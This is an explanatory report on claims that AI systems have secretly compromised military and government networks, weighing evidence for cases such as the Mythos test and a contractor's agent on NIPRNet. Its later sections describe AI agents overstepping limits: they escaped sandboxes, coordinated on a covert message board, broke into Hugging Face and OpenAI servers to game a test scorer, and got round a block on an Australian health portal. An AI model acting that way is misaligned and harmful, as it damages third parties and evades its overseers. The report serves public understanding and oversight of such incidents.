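# AI systems and the secret compromise of military networks: evidence, capability and governance

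## What is a military network, and what counts as compromising it?

A military network is a set of linked computers that a defence ministry and its armed forces use for work such as paying soldiers, ordering spare parts, sharing intelligence, planning operations and passing orders. Compromising a network means gaining access to it, or control over it, without its owner's authorisation. During 2026, the question of whether an AI system had already done this in secret, and if so whether anyone had told it to, spread from specialists to the public.

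Much of the alarm goes back to 11 June, when US Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. The tool was Anthropic's model Mythos. An official quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) said more narrowly that the model had identified flaws during an authorised test. In late November, AFP's *US military says cyber systems secure after reports of Air Force hack* (2026) listed reported hacks of the CIA, the FBI and an Air Force cloud platform. At the start of December, the Associated Press' *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) included a warning about AI from Prime Minister Mark Carney. No report up to early December confirms that an AI broke into a defence network on its own initiative.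 But "broke into" can mean very different things, depending on which network it was, how far the intruder got and who set the AI to work.

### One country, many networks

The US Department of Defense runs three main networks, each for a different level of secrecy. NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, is the everyday network. It carries unclassified applications that support combat and gives users controlled access to the internet, according to the Pentagon descriptions in the Nautilus Institute's *SIPRNET* (2007). SIPRNet carries material classified up to secret. According to the same descriptions, it was the department's largest command-and-control data network and carried planning and other classified warfighting applications. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top-secret material, mainly for intelligence work. Agencies also have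 their own internal networks. A former National Security Agency (NSA) official told CNN that the NSA's was "more of a network of networks", as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*.

A breach of NIPRNet can do real damage even if it leaves the classified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, untouched. NIPRNet holds "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which only certain people may see or pass on. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker quoted in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, warned that details which look unclassified one by one can together reveal something that would be classified.

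Compromises of cloud platforms are harder to classify because many applications share them. The Air Force's Cloud One uses services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. Its applications include some for pay and personnel, one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations, and one that collates air-defence radar data from across North America, according to Reuters in *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*. An intruder on such a platform might see payroll data or information much closer to operations.

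Contractors build and run a good part of military networks. SAIC was prime contractor for Cloud One until 2025, when Leidos took over. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, examined "digital escorting", an arrangement in which Microsoft ran technical support for the Department of Defense through China. The people with everyday access to a defence system may therefore work for a company and be based on another continent. A break-in at a supplier can also expose military data even if no military-owned machine is breached.

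Weapon systems such as aircraft and missile batteries also have computers, which run their sensors, engines and fire control and exchange data with planning and maintenance systems over certain links or at certain times. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications used to warn of a nuclear attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, command posts, and links to submarines, bombers and missile crews. Breaking into an office network does not by itself give an intruder access to any of these systems. How much it helps depends on what connects the office network to them.

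### Air gaps and the points where data crosses

News reports usually describe SIPRNet and JWICS as "air-gapped", meaning separated from the internet and other outside networks. Under the strict official US definition, an air gap between two systems means that they have no physical connection and that data passes between them only manually, under human control. The Estonian glossary AKIT reproduces this definition, under *air gap (2)*, from a glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body.

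People on a classified network need weather data, software updates and reports from outside. A cross domain solution is a controlled transfer point for such traffic between networks of different classification. The definition from the US standards agency NIST allows manual transfer, automatic transfer or both. With automatic transfer, the two networks have no air gap in the strict sense, however well the device filters the traffic. Waterfall Security's *Cross Domain Solutions eBook* (2025) cautions that people now use "air gap" loosely for this arrangement too, and for networks that reach the internet only indirectly. Waterfall Security is a vendor in this market, but its caution fits the official definitions. Describing a network as air-gapped therefore does not make clear which kind of separation is meant.

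A separated network also has many access points. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) checked whether the Army, Navy and Air Force had corrected weaknesses that earlier reports had found in the physical and logical protection of those points. People also move tools from one network to another. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, WIRED noted that the military often tests tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks. Williams worried that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then do something malicious on a classified network.

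Nobody outside an air-gapped network can steer malicious code inside it, or read what the code collects, unless someone can get messages in and data out. An air gap is therefore often better at preventing remote control than at keeping malicious software out. It also does little to stop people who already have permission to be inside. Most of the publicly known compromises of JWICS came from insiders with legitimate access, including Chelsea Manning.

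### The stages of an intrusion

Security professionals break an intrusion into stages. The order varies and intruders often go back a step, but the usual outline is this:

- Reconnaissance: the intruder learns what systems the target has and who uses them.
- First access: the intruder gets into one machine or account, for instance through a vulnerability (a flaw that could let someone in) or with a stolen password.
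- Higher privilege: privilege is what an account is allowed to do. Ordinary users have little and administrators have the most, so intruders try to move up.
- Lateral movement: the intruder goes from the first machine to others on the same network.
- Persistence: the intruder arranges to keep access after a restart, a password change or a clean-up.
- Theft or disruption: the intruder copies data out, alters it, or stops something from working.

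AI tools can help attackers move through these stages faster. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to automate several of them. The bureau said the tool greatly reduces the time needed to chain attack techniques together, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). In some incidents attackers went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, IBTimes UK reported in *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. However, privileged access to one organisation's systems still falls short of control over a country's defence network.

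### Example: a clerk's account at a supply depot

In this invented case, a clerk at an air base orders tyres and engine filters through a website on the unclassified network. An intruder obtains the clerk's password and logs in.

By the definition above, this is a compromise, and a newspaper could truthfully report that someone had hacked a military network. The intruder can read the depot's orders and perhaps place a false one.

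With the clerk's account, the intruder cannot install software and can see only one depot's orders. Seeing every depot's orders would require administrator privileges. To reach the system that schedules aircraft repairs, the intruder would have to move to other machines and evade any monitoring on the base. Secret operational plans are on a different network with no direct route from the website, and the aircraft's own computers are separate from both. If the clerk changes the password and the intruder has not set up another way in, the intruder loses access.

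The breach still matters, because a foreign analyst might infer from a week of orders for one type of engine part which squadron is preparing to move. But to get from the clerk's computer to the aircraft, an attacker would have to complete several separate steps, each of which can fail or set off an alarm.

### Found, exploited, held, used

An intruder may have found a vulnerability, exploited it with a method that works against the real system, kept the resulting access over time, or used that access to cause an effect. These four claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. The official who described the Mythos test to the Associated Press distinguished finding from exploiting, saying that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Many flaws are of no use to an intruder because another safeguard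 blocks the attack or the affected machine holds nothing of interest.

A Department of Defense training glossary defines "access" as the "opportunity to make use of" a resource of an information system, so an intruder can have access without using it. In the Cloud One breach, public reports leave unclear whether the intruders used theirs. One of Reuters' sources said that they had exploited a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators run the whole platform. From there they could in theory have checked the status of aircraft or the movement of spare parts. Reuters could not establish whether they had done so, who they were, or whether they had taken any data. A source in the Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) called the breach a minor nuisance that had affected no mission-critical or classified system.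 Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and AFP noted that the Pentagon did not specifically deny a breach. None of the three reports identifies an AI as the intruder.

The reports also leave the dwell time, the period between an intrusion and its discovery, uncertain. The Associated Press' source dated the intrusion to early 2026, and Reuters' sources said it was discovered within about a month of the agency's November report. Together, these accounts suggest the intruders would have had access for most of the year. But AFP, citing Federal News Network, puts the discovery "earlier in the year". The dwell time matters because months of undetected access allow much more spying than a few days.

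A network can also go down without an intrusion. Patches and faulty equipment take networks offline, so an outage alone is weak evidence of a compromise. When the NSA's classified internal network went down in November 2026, the agency attributed the outage to routine maintenance, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had no evidence of hostile activity (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

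Intruders who use their access may be spying or committing sabotage. A spy reads and copies data and usually wants the system to keep running so that the information keeps coming, while a saboteur deletes or falsifies data or stops a service, and may accept being discovered. Spying can do harm even where nothing is classified. The CIA system breached in 2026 held open-source research, but an analyst's searches can show which governments and military developments interest the agency. Defenders who find an intruder early may be unable to tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage, since the same access allows both and a spy can later decide to commit sabotage.

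### Three roles for an AI

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out many steps towards a goal. It can play three roles in an intrusion.

In a red-team test, such as the Mythos exercise, the owner authorises a break-in attempt to find weaknesses. However deep the agent gets, it has not compromised the network in the sense used here as long as it stays within what the owner allowed. The distinction depends on authorisation because the same software can be used in both tests and attacks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reported that programs built for security testing were turning up in real intrusions.

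An AI agent may do nearly all the work of an attack and still be a tool of the attackers who direct it. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign against about 30 targets that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AFP reported that the company's Claude model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the activity while humans kept strategic oversight (*Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks*, 2025). The attackers had got past the model's safeguards by posing as security professionals on an authorised test. The agent was "autonomous" in the sense that it needed few instructions along the way, but humans had chosen the goal.

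In the remaining role, an agent acts on a system without permission from either its operator or the system's owner. Such an act need not be a break-in. During Anthropic's internal tests in 2026, an agent assigned to fill in a copy of a government form moved to the real website when the copy failed, and left twenty incomplete visa applications there. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* reports that the US State Department said its systems had not been compromised.

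An AI's mere presence inside a classified system belongs to none of the three. According to a former Pentagon official in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude had permission to work in parts of the Pentagon's classified environment, where it operated more as a chatbot than as a free-roaming agent and had no connection to weapons.

WIRED reported a harder case in October 2026. An Accenture contractor allegedly gave a personal Claude agent the login to a system on NIPRNet, and the agent appears to have sent credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. If the account is right, this was a compromise because the agent did not have permission to use the system, even though the contractor did. No attacker is known to have been involved. The contractor's instructions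 to the agent are not public, so it is unclear whether the agent also acted without authorisation when it transferred the data.

"Secretly" means something different in each role. In an authorised test, the network's owner knows about the intrusion, but the results may be kept from the public, and the red team may not warn the staff who watch the network, because the owner wants to know whether they will notice. Attackers hide the intrusion from the owner, who may discover it without learning that an AI carried it out. When an AI agent acts on its own, its operator may know as little about the intrusion as the victim does.

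That last kind of secrecy can have an ordinary cause, such as logs that nobody reads. Deliberate concealment by the agent is a much stronger claim and would need evidence such as deleted records or a false account of its actions. WIRED's sources said the contractor's agent ran for two months before anyone identified it. Neither IBTimes UK nor The Vanguard USA reports any sign that it was hiding.

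## Has an AI already compromised a defence network?

No public evidence shows that an AI has compromised a defence network on its own initiative. The closest case is the Accenture contractor's agent on NIPRNet. If WIRED's anonymous sources are right, that incident would count as a compromise, but no one has shown that the agent set out to break in. The other prominent claims of 2026 concern an authorised test, two breaches by unidentified intruders and an outage.

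Four questions help to tell these cases apart. Did the system's owner authorise the activity? Was the system live, or was it a copy on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks without touching real systems? Did anyone exploit a flaw, or only find one? Who reported it? The last question matters a great deal because most of the accounts come from anonymous sources. A government could also keep a known breach secret, so the answers can only cover what is public.

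### The Mythos test on classified systems

Senator Warner said on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, he was repeating what General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him in a private briefing.

Warner made the remark while arguing that developers should have to submit advanced models for testing before release. The hearing was an open session on AI, innovation and affordability, according to the Senate Banking Committee's official notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The four witnesses came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research group AI Now. None represented the NSA, Cyber Command or Anthropic, so none was well placed to confirm or correct the remark.

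The Economist printed the quotation three days later in *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), an article about a US order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. The article did not mention a test. Its author, Shashank Joshi, later wrote on X that "it would be a mistake to read that literally" and that he should have added caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Joshi thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. His use of the word "surely" suggests that he was inferring this, not repeating what someone who had seen the test told him.

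As the claim spread, it came to look better sourced than it was. *NSA director*, a forum post by ricksunny (2026), linked to The Economist's article under a headline that attributed the quotation directly to the NSA's head and left out the senator. NDTV Profit described the Senate hearing as a briefing at which Rudd himself made the claim. It also reported "our classified systems", which could belong to any part of the government, as the NSA's own. On social media the story became "NSA confirms a breach". The NSA had not confirmed a breach, and IBTimes UK noted that the agency had issued no official statement.

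The anonymous official who spoke to the Associated Press on 23 June gave a different account, saying that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the test. The test was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) repeated this account without independently confirming it. The White House, Anthropic and the Department of Defense did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Despite the coverage, the public evidence consists mainly of a senator's account of what a general said and statements from an unnamed official.

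#### Did Mythos break in or only find flaws?

The official distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them only when describing those first hours. The account therefore leaves open whether Mythos exploited the flaws later, or whether human testers did so with its help.

The two accounts also differ in that Warner spoke of almost all classified systems and the official spoke of certain vulnerabilities. Both could be right, because a single flaw could affect nearly every classified system if it were in a program they all run. Warner may also have misunderstood Rudd, or one of them may have shortened "found a way in" to "broke in". There is no public evidence to show which explanation is correct.

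#### Was it authorised, and was the system live?

An authorised test is by far the best-supported explanation. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its restrictions on military use. That is a reason to doubt that the agency would have invited Mythos in, but TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, guiding its use of Mythos and adapting the model to particular tasks. This fits the official's account, and none of the reports that question Warner's wording offers evidence of an outside attack.

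It is less clear whether the test ran on live systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, wrote that intelligence agencies ran the model against their own classified environments. "Environment" could mean the networks analysts use every day or copies set up for the test. The difference affects what the result shows, because a copy may lack the monitoring and watchful staff that an intruder would face on the real network.

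If the systems were air-gapped, someone presumably had to bring the model inside or connect it to them. A test that begins inside a network measures how well the network withstands an intruder who has already got in, but provides little evidence about whether Mythos could have got in from the internet.

The public also does not know which systems the agencies tested, what accounts or information the testers gave the model, how much people helped it, whether defenders noticed, or whether anyone has since fixed the flaws. Whether the flaws have been fixed may be the most urgent question. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government in a letter that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good". If they were right, another model could find the same flaws, though they were arguing against the restrictions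 on the models and so had a reason to play down how unusual Mythos was. The New York Times reported that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic, which may have made it harder for the agency to continue the work.

#### Foreign networks

The debate about Mythos has focused almost entirely on American networks. Yet the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations, and a person close to the arrangement said it would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether anyone had used Mythos in a live operation, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

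If the NSA had used Mythos to enter a foreign military network, an AI would have helped to compromise a defence network in secret, but humans would have directed the attack. No public evidence shows that this has happened, though neither side would have much reason to announce it.

### The contractor's agent on NIPRNet

WIRED reported on 29 October that, according to its sources, the agent ran in a live production environment that several intelligence agencies shared.

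The contractor reportedly gave the agent a login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers on the contractor's behalf. According to The Vanguard USA, citing WIRED, the login carried administrative access and let the agent bypass the security controls of the normal login process. The agent also needed an internet connection to do its work. An unapproved AI therefore ended up inside NIPRNet with an administrator's powers without anyone having to find or exploit a flaw in the network.

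The more serious allegation is that the agent sent credentials and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website. Matt Triner, founder of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, said such a map could help an attacker identify important machines and see how systems connect. A source quoted in TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* feared that someone might now be able to log in unnoticed. WIRED found no indication that hackers had reached a classified system.

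Why the agent would have sent the data is unclear. The US standards agency NIST had earlier flagged the website as high-risk because of a vulnerability that could let attackers slip instructions to an AI coding agent and steal credentials, IBTimes UK reported. Three explanations are therefore open:

- The agent used the website as an ordinary part of its coding work and sent more than it should have.
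- An outsider manipulated the agent through the website, in which case the agent was a tool of an attacker whom the contractor knew nothing about.
- The agent sent the data for some purpose of its own.

There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the website's flaw in this incident. The third explanation also has no public evidence behind it, and it would need the most evidence because ordinary carelessness with data could produce the same transfer. Records of the agent's session, including the contractor's instructions and any text the website sent back, could probably show which explanation is right, but nobody has published them.

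All of this depends on WIRED's unnamed sources. TechRadar described the leak of login credentials as confirmed, while IBTimes UK and The Vanguard USA kept WIRED's more cautious wording, that the agent "appears" to have sent them. All three drew on WIRED, so TechRadar's firmer wording is not additional evidence.

Accenture's denial is also hard to interpret. The company rejected the allegations and said it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who carried out the independent investigation it cited, or whether it denied that the contractor had connected the agent and that data had left the network. The statement could mean that nothing happened, or that something happened which, in Accenture's view, broke no rule. WIRED's sources said the company did not at first report the incident to the government, and that employees who learned of the connection did not treat it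 as urgent. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks.

If the sources are right, the compromise happened because a person wanted help with coding, and the agent had no authorisation. The Department of Defense barred even its own staff from using Claude. When WIRED asked Anthropic about the case, the company pointed to its usage policy, which forbids users to bypass security controls without authorisation.

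### The CIA and ODNI breach

*Another Cybersecurity Breach of U.S. Intel* (reinheitsgebot, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from 24 November. According to the summary, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, had recently discovered a breach that exposed some of their unclassified information. Both organisations handle intelligence that the military uses, but neither is part of the armed forces, so the affected systems are not strictly military networks.

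Officials reportedly suspect that the intruders used ARTEX, the AI hacking tool that the FBI had warned about earlier that month, and IBTimes UK described the hack in a headline as "linked" to the tool. If the suspicion is correct, an AI probably did part of the work in a real break-in at two intelligence organisations, on behalf of people who had chosen the target.

Knowing which tool was used would do little to identify those people. ARTEX is open-source software, so many groups can run it, and the FBI said that both cybercriminals and state-aligned hackers were doing so. Traces of the tool also would not show how much of the attack it had carried out. An intruder might use it to survey a network and do everything else by hand, or let it run most of the attack. Investigators would need to reconstruct the intrusion step by step to determine which had happened, and the public accounts contain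 no such reconstruction.

### The Air Force's Cloud One

The Cloud One breach has a much weaker connection to AI than the CIA case, but it is more plausibly a compromise of a military system. The platform was live, the reports describe hackers rather than testers, and one of Reuters' anonymous sources said the hackers had exploited a flaw, not just found one.

No report says that the intruders used an AI. The breach became associated with AI largely because news of it came out in the same month as the FBI's warning about ARTEX and the report on the CIA and ODNI.

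The known facts could fit an attack with or without AI. Human intruders exploited vulnerabilities in cloud platforms long before language models existed, and a long period of undetected access does not show that AI was involved. Evidence of AI involvement would have to come from inside the investigation, for example from software the intruders left on the platform or an AI company's records of a customer's activity.

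### The NSANet outage

NSANet, the NSA's classified internal network, went offline on Tuesday 17 November, and CNN first reported the outage. In a statement quoted by Tucker and Toropin, the NSA described the outage as scheduled maintenance and said its mission-critical capabilities were still fully operational. It gave no further details of the cause or extent of the problem.

RadarOnline's *NSA's Top-Secret Communications Network Goes Down Amid 'Heightened' Threat Warning* (2026) gathered accounts from several other news organisations. A White House spokesperson, Lauren Bis, told Newsmax that there was no evidence of a cyberattack. A person familiar with the situation told The Wall Street Journal that a software update meant to patch the system caused the outage. This is compatible with the NSA's statement, since patching is a normal part of maintenance.

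The NSA told employees to stagger their arrivals, and a single anonymous source attributed this to a "heightened security threat". The NSA's statement contains nothing similar. The source's claim is a reason to seek a fuller explanation from the agency, but it is not evidence that anyone had entered the network.

#### The PHP patches

Reports have also linked the patching to flaws that people used AI to help find in PHP, a common web programming language. The NSA's statement does not mention PHP, so this link is less certain than the maintenance itself. If the link is real, AI contributed to the outage only indirectly.

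In outline, someone would use an AI model to find a flaw in the code of a widely used program, and the program's developers would publish a corrected version. Attackers can compare the old version with the new one to work out what the flaw was, so organisations that run the program would hurry to update it. On a large network with many connected applications, a hurried update can stop something from working.

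All of this can happen without anyone breaking into the network. A patch shows that a flaw existed, but not that an intruder had used it. If AI tools keep finding flaws faster than people did, administrators will have to install more patches in less time, and outages of this kind may become more common even where no attack has succeeded.

#### Why outages invite claims of attack

The NSANet outage came at the end of a week of computer failures. On the previous Friday a fault had halted air traffic across the United States. On the Monday JPMorgan Chase had a technical problem, and United Airlines had an outage that delayed departures. Tucker and Toropin reported that nobody had attributed any of these failures to a cyberattack. Even so, someone following the news that week could easily have seen them as one campaign.

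Real attacks were also in the news. Hours before the NSA's trouble became public, security researchers reported that hackers had inserted malicious code into website tools used by 178 organisations, including CNN and Zoom. The FBI's warning about ARTEX was also circulating, but officials had not established a connection between the ARTEX attacks and the outage.

Secrecy makes such guesses difficult to refute. An airline can often describe the fault that grounded its aircraft, but an agency that runs a classified network may be unable to say which software failed without telling adversaries something about the network. Its explanation is therefore likely to be short and to sound evasive, whether or not it is true. If the agency says on the first day that there is "no evidence" of an attack, it means that investigators have not found any so far, and they may have had little time to look.

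The NSA has had a longer failure with an ordinary cause. In January 2000, a technical fault disabled computers at its headquarters for nearly three days. A case that an AI had attacked NSANet would need evidence of unauthorised access and evidence that an AI was responsible. The public accounts of the outage contain neither.

### The cases compared

| Case | Authorised? | Live system? | Flaw found or exploited? | Who says so? | Verdict |
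|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos test, disclosed June 2026 | Yes, according to an official | Not disclosed | Found within hours; whether anyone exploited the flaws is not public | Warner, citing Rudd; an anonymous official quoted by the Associated Press | Authorised test, not a compromise |
| Claude agent on NIPRNet, reported October 2026 | No, if the account is right | Yes | Neither was needed; the contractor supplied a login | WIRED's anonymous sources; Accenture rejects the allegations | Possible compromise by an AI agent; no evidence that it set out to break in |
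| CIA and ODNI, reported November 2026 | No | Yes, but not military | Information exposed; method not public | The New York Times; officials reportedly suspect ARTEX | Breach reported; use of AI suspected; no sign that an AI chose the target |
| Cloud One, reported November 2026 | No | Yes | Exploited, according to one source | Anonymous sources quoted by Reuters and the Associated Press | Probable compromise of a military platform; no evidence of AI |
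| NSANet outage, November 2026 | Maintenance, according to the NSA | Yes | No intrusion reported | The NSA and the White House; anonymous sources | Outage, with no evidence of a compromise |

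## What have AI agents broken into without being told to?

AI agents have broken into an AI company's servers, an Australian government statistics portal and the research systems of their own developer, each time while working on a task that did not call for it. None of these targets was a military network. These cases are better documented than the claims about NIPRNet and the NSA, because the companies that ran the agents have admitted the break-ins. In the largest case, outside investigators also read the agents' records.

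### The Hugging Face intrusion

#### The assigned task

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to build a working exploit. To prove success, the agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to reach only by breaking in. The instructions made clear that only the specified vulnerability counted. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public models carry, to see what the models could do without them.

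Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open access to the internet. About 95 percent of the agents that took part in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These shares come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

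ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents with an unsolvable task and a large computing budget kept looking for another way to pass.

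#### Two months of warnings

The behaviour had begun in May, during training. On 12 May an agent that could not open a file it needed left a note in a shared software store, asking any other agent with the file to upload it. OpenAI provided the store so that agents could install programs. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around then.

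On 26 June agents gained administrator privileges on the store. The next day, staff traced a monitoring alert to the ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline. Responders discovered only while investigating the outage that agents had controlled the store for more than a week.

OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The company says its incident-response leaders did not yet know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Some of that judgement relies on hindsight, but the June alert had already led staff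 to the right test.

#### From message board to attack

On 8 July agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents acted as coordinators, and one of these sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected it to hold material about their test. On 10 July an agent found working logins of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

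Less than 13 hours after first running commands in one server process, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of linked servers. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. No person directed them as they broke in, gained higher privileges, moved between systems and stole code and credentials.

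The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

#### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

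OpenAI discovered the connection while investigating another intrusion. On 19 July, agents in further ExploitGym runs took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and a monitoring tool raised an alert. While tracing that activity on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

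OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents. Sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

The agents had time to act even after a prompt alert, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. About four hours later, agents gained full control of an underlying machine. Responders did not begin to stop the test runs until 17:37, three minutes after an agent had completed one of the test's challenges.

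#### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

The difference arose because the agents had worked out on the board, within hours of setting it up, how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They already had the answers, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They hoped that Hugging Face held the scorer's code, or records of earlier test runs that would show how to get past the check.

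Hundreds of agents attacked a real company for help in getting round that check, but OpenAI had not put it in place. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

To identify the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier test records. Asked for one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they find the two motives hard to separate. The evidence favours their account over OpenAI's, though in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test.

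#### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They reported that it made errors and tended to favor the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

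OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July and so excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information from the text. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from the board, but statements about why the agents acted are less certain.

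### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had entered a government system three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June, the agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its abilities. A statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused it some of the information it requested, and the agent found a way round the block. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it had decided to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

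The agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said that the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but their contents are not public.

Marles called the impact relatively minor and said the Medicare system itself had not been compromised. He may well be right about Medicare as a whole, because the portal is separate from the systems that hold patients' details. But the portal was compromised in the sense used here, because the agent got into files that the portal's owner had tried to keep from it.

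OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. It took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, passed the matter to the national cyber security centre on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said an inquiry would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

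Albanese also named three other public bodies whose websites the agents might have used: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles later said the activity on those sites appeared to be entirely normal and had involved only public information. The evidence so far does not show that any of these three bodies was hacked.

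### US government websites

OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, including those of the Department of Education, the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, the Associated Press reported. The activity included failed attempts to get in, the use of credentials that agents had found online, and access to data that was already public.

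A failed attempt is evidence of what an agent will try, but it gives the agent no access. Public data on a website is there to be read, even if the agent made an unusual request to get it. Logging in with someone else's credentials is more serious, because finding a password on the internet does not give a stranger permission to use it. The Hugging Face attack began in much the same way.

### Incidents in other companies' tests

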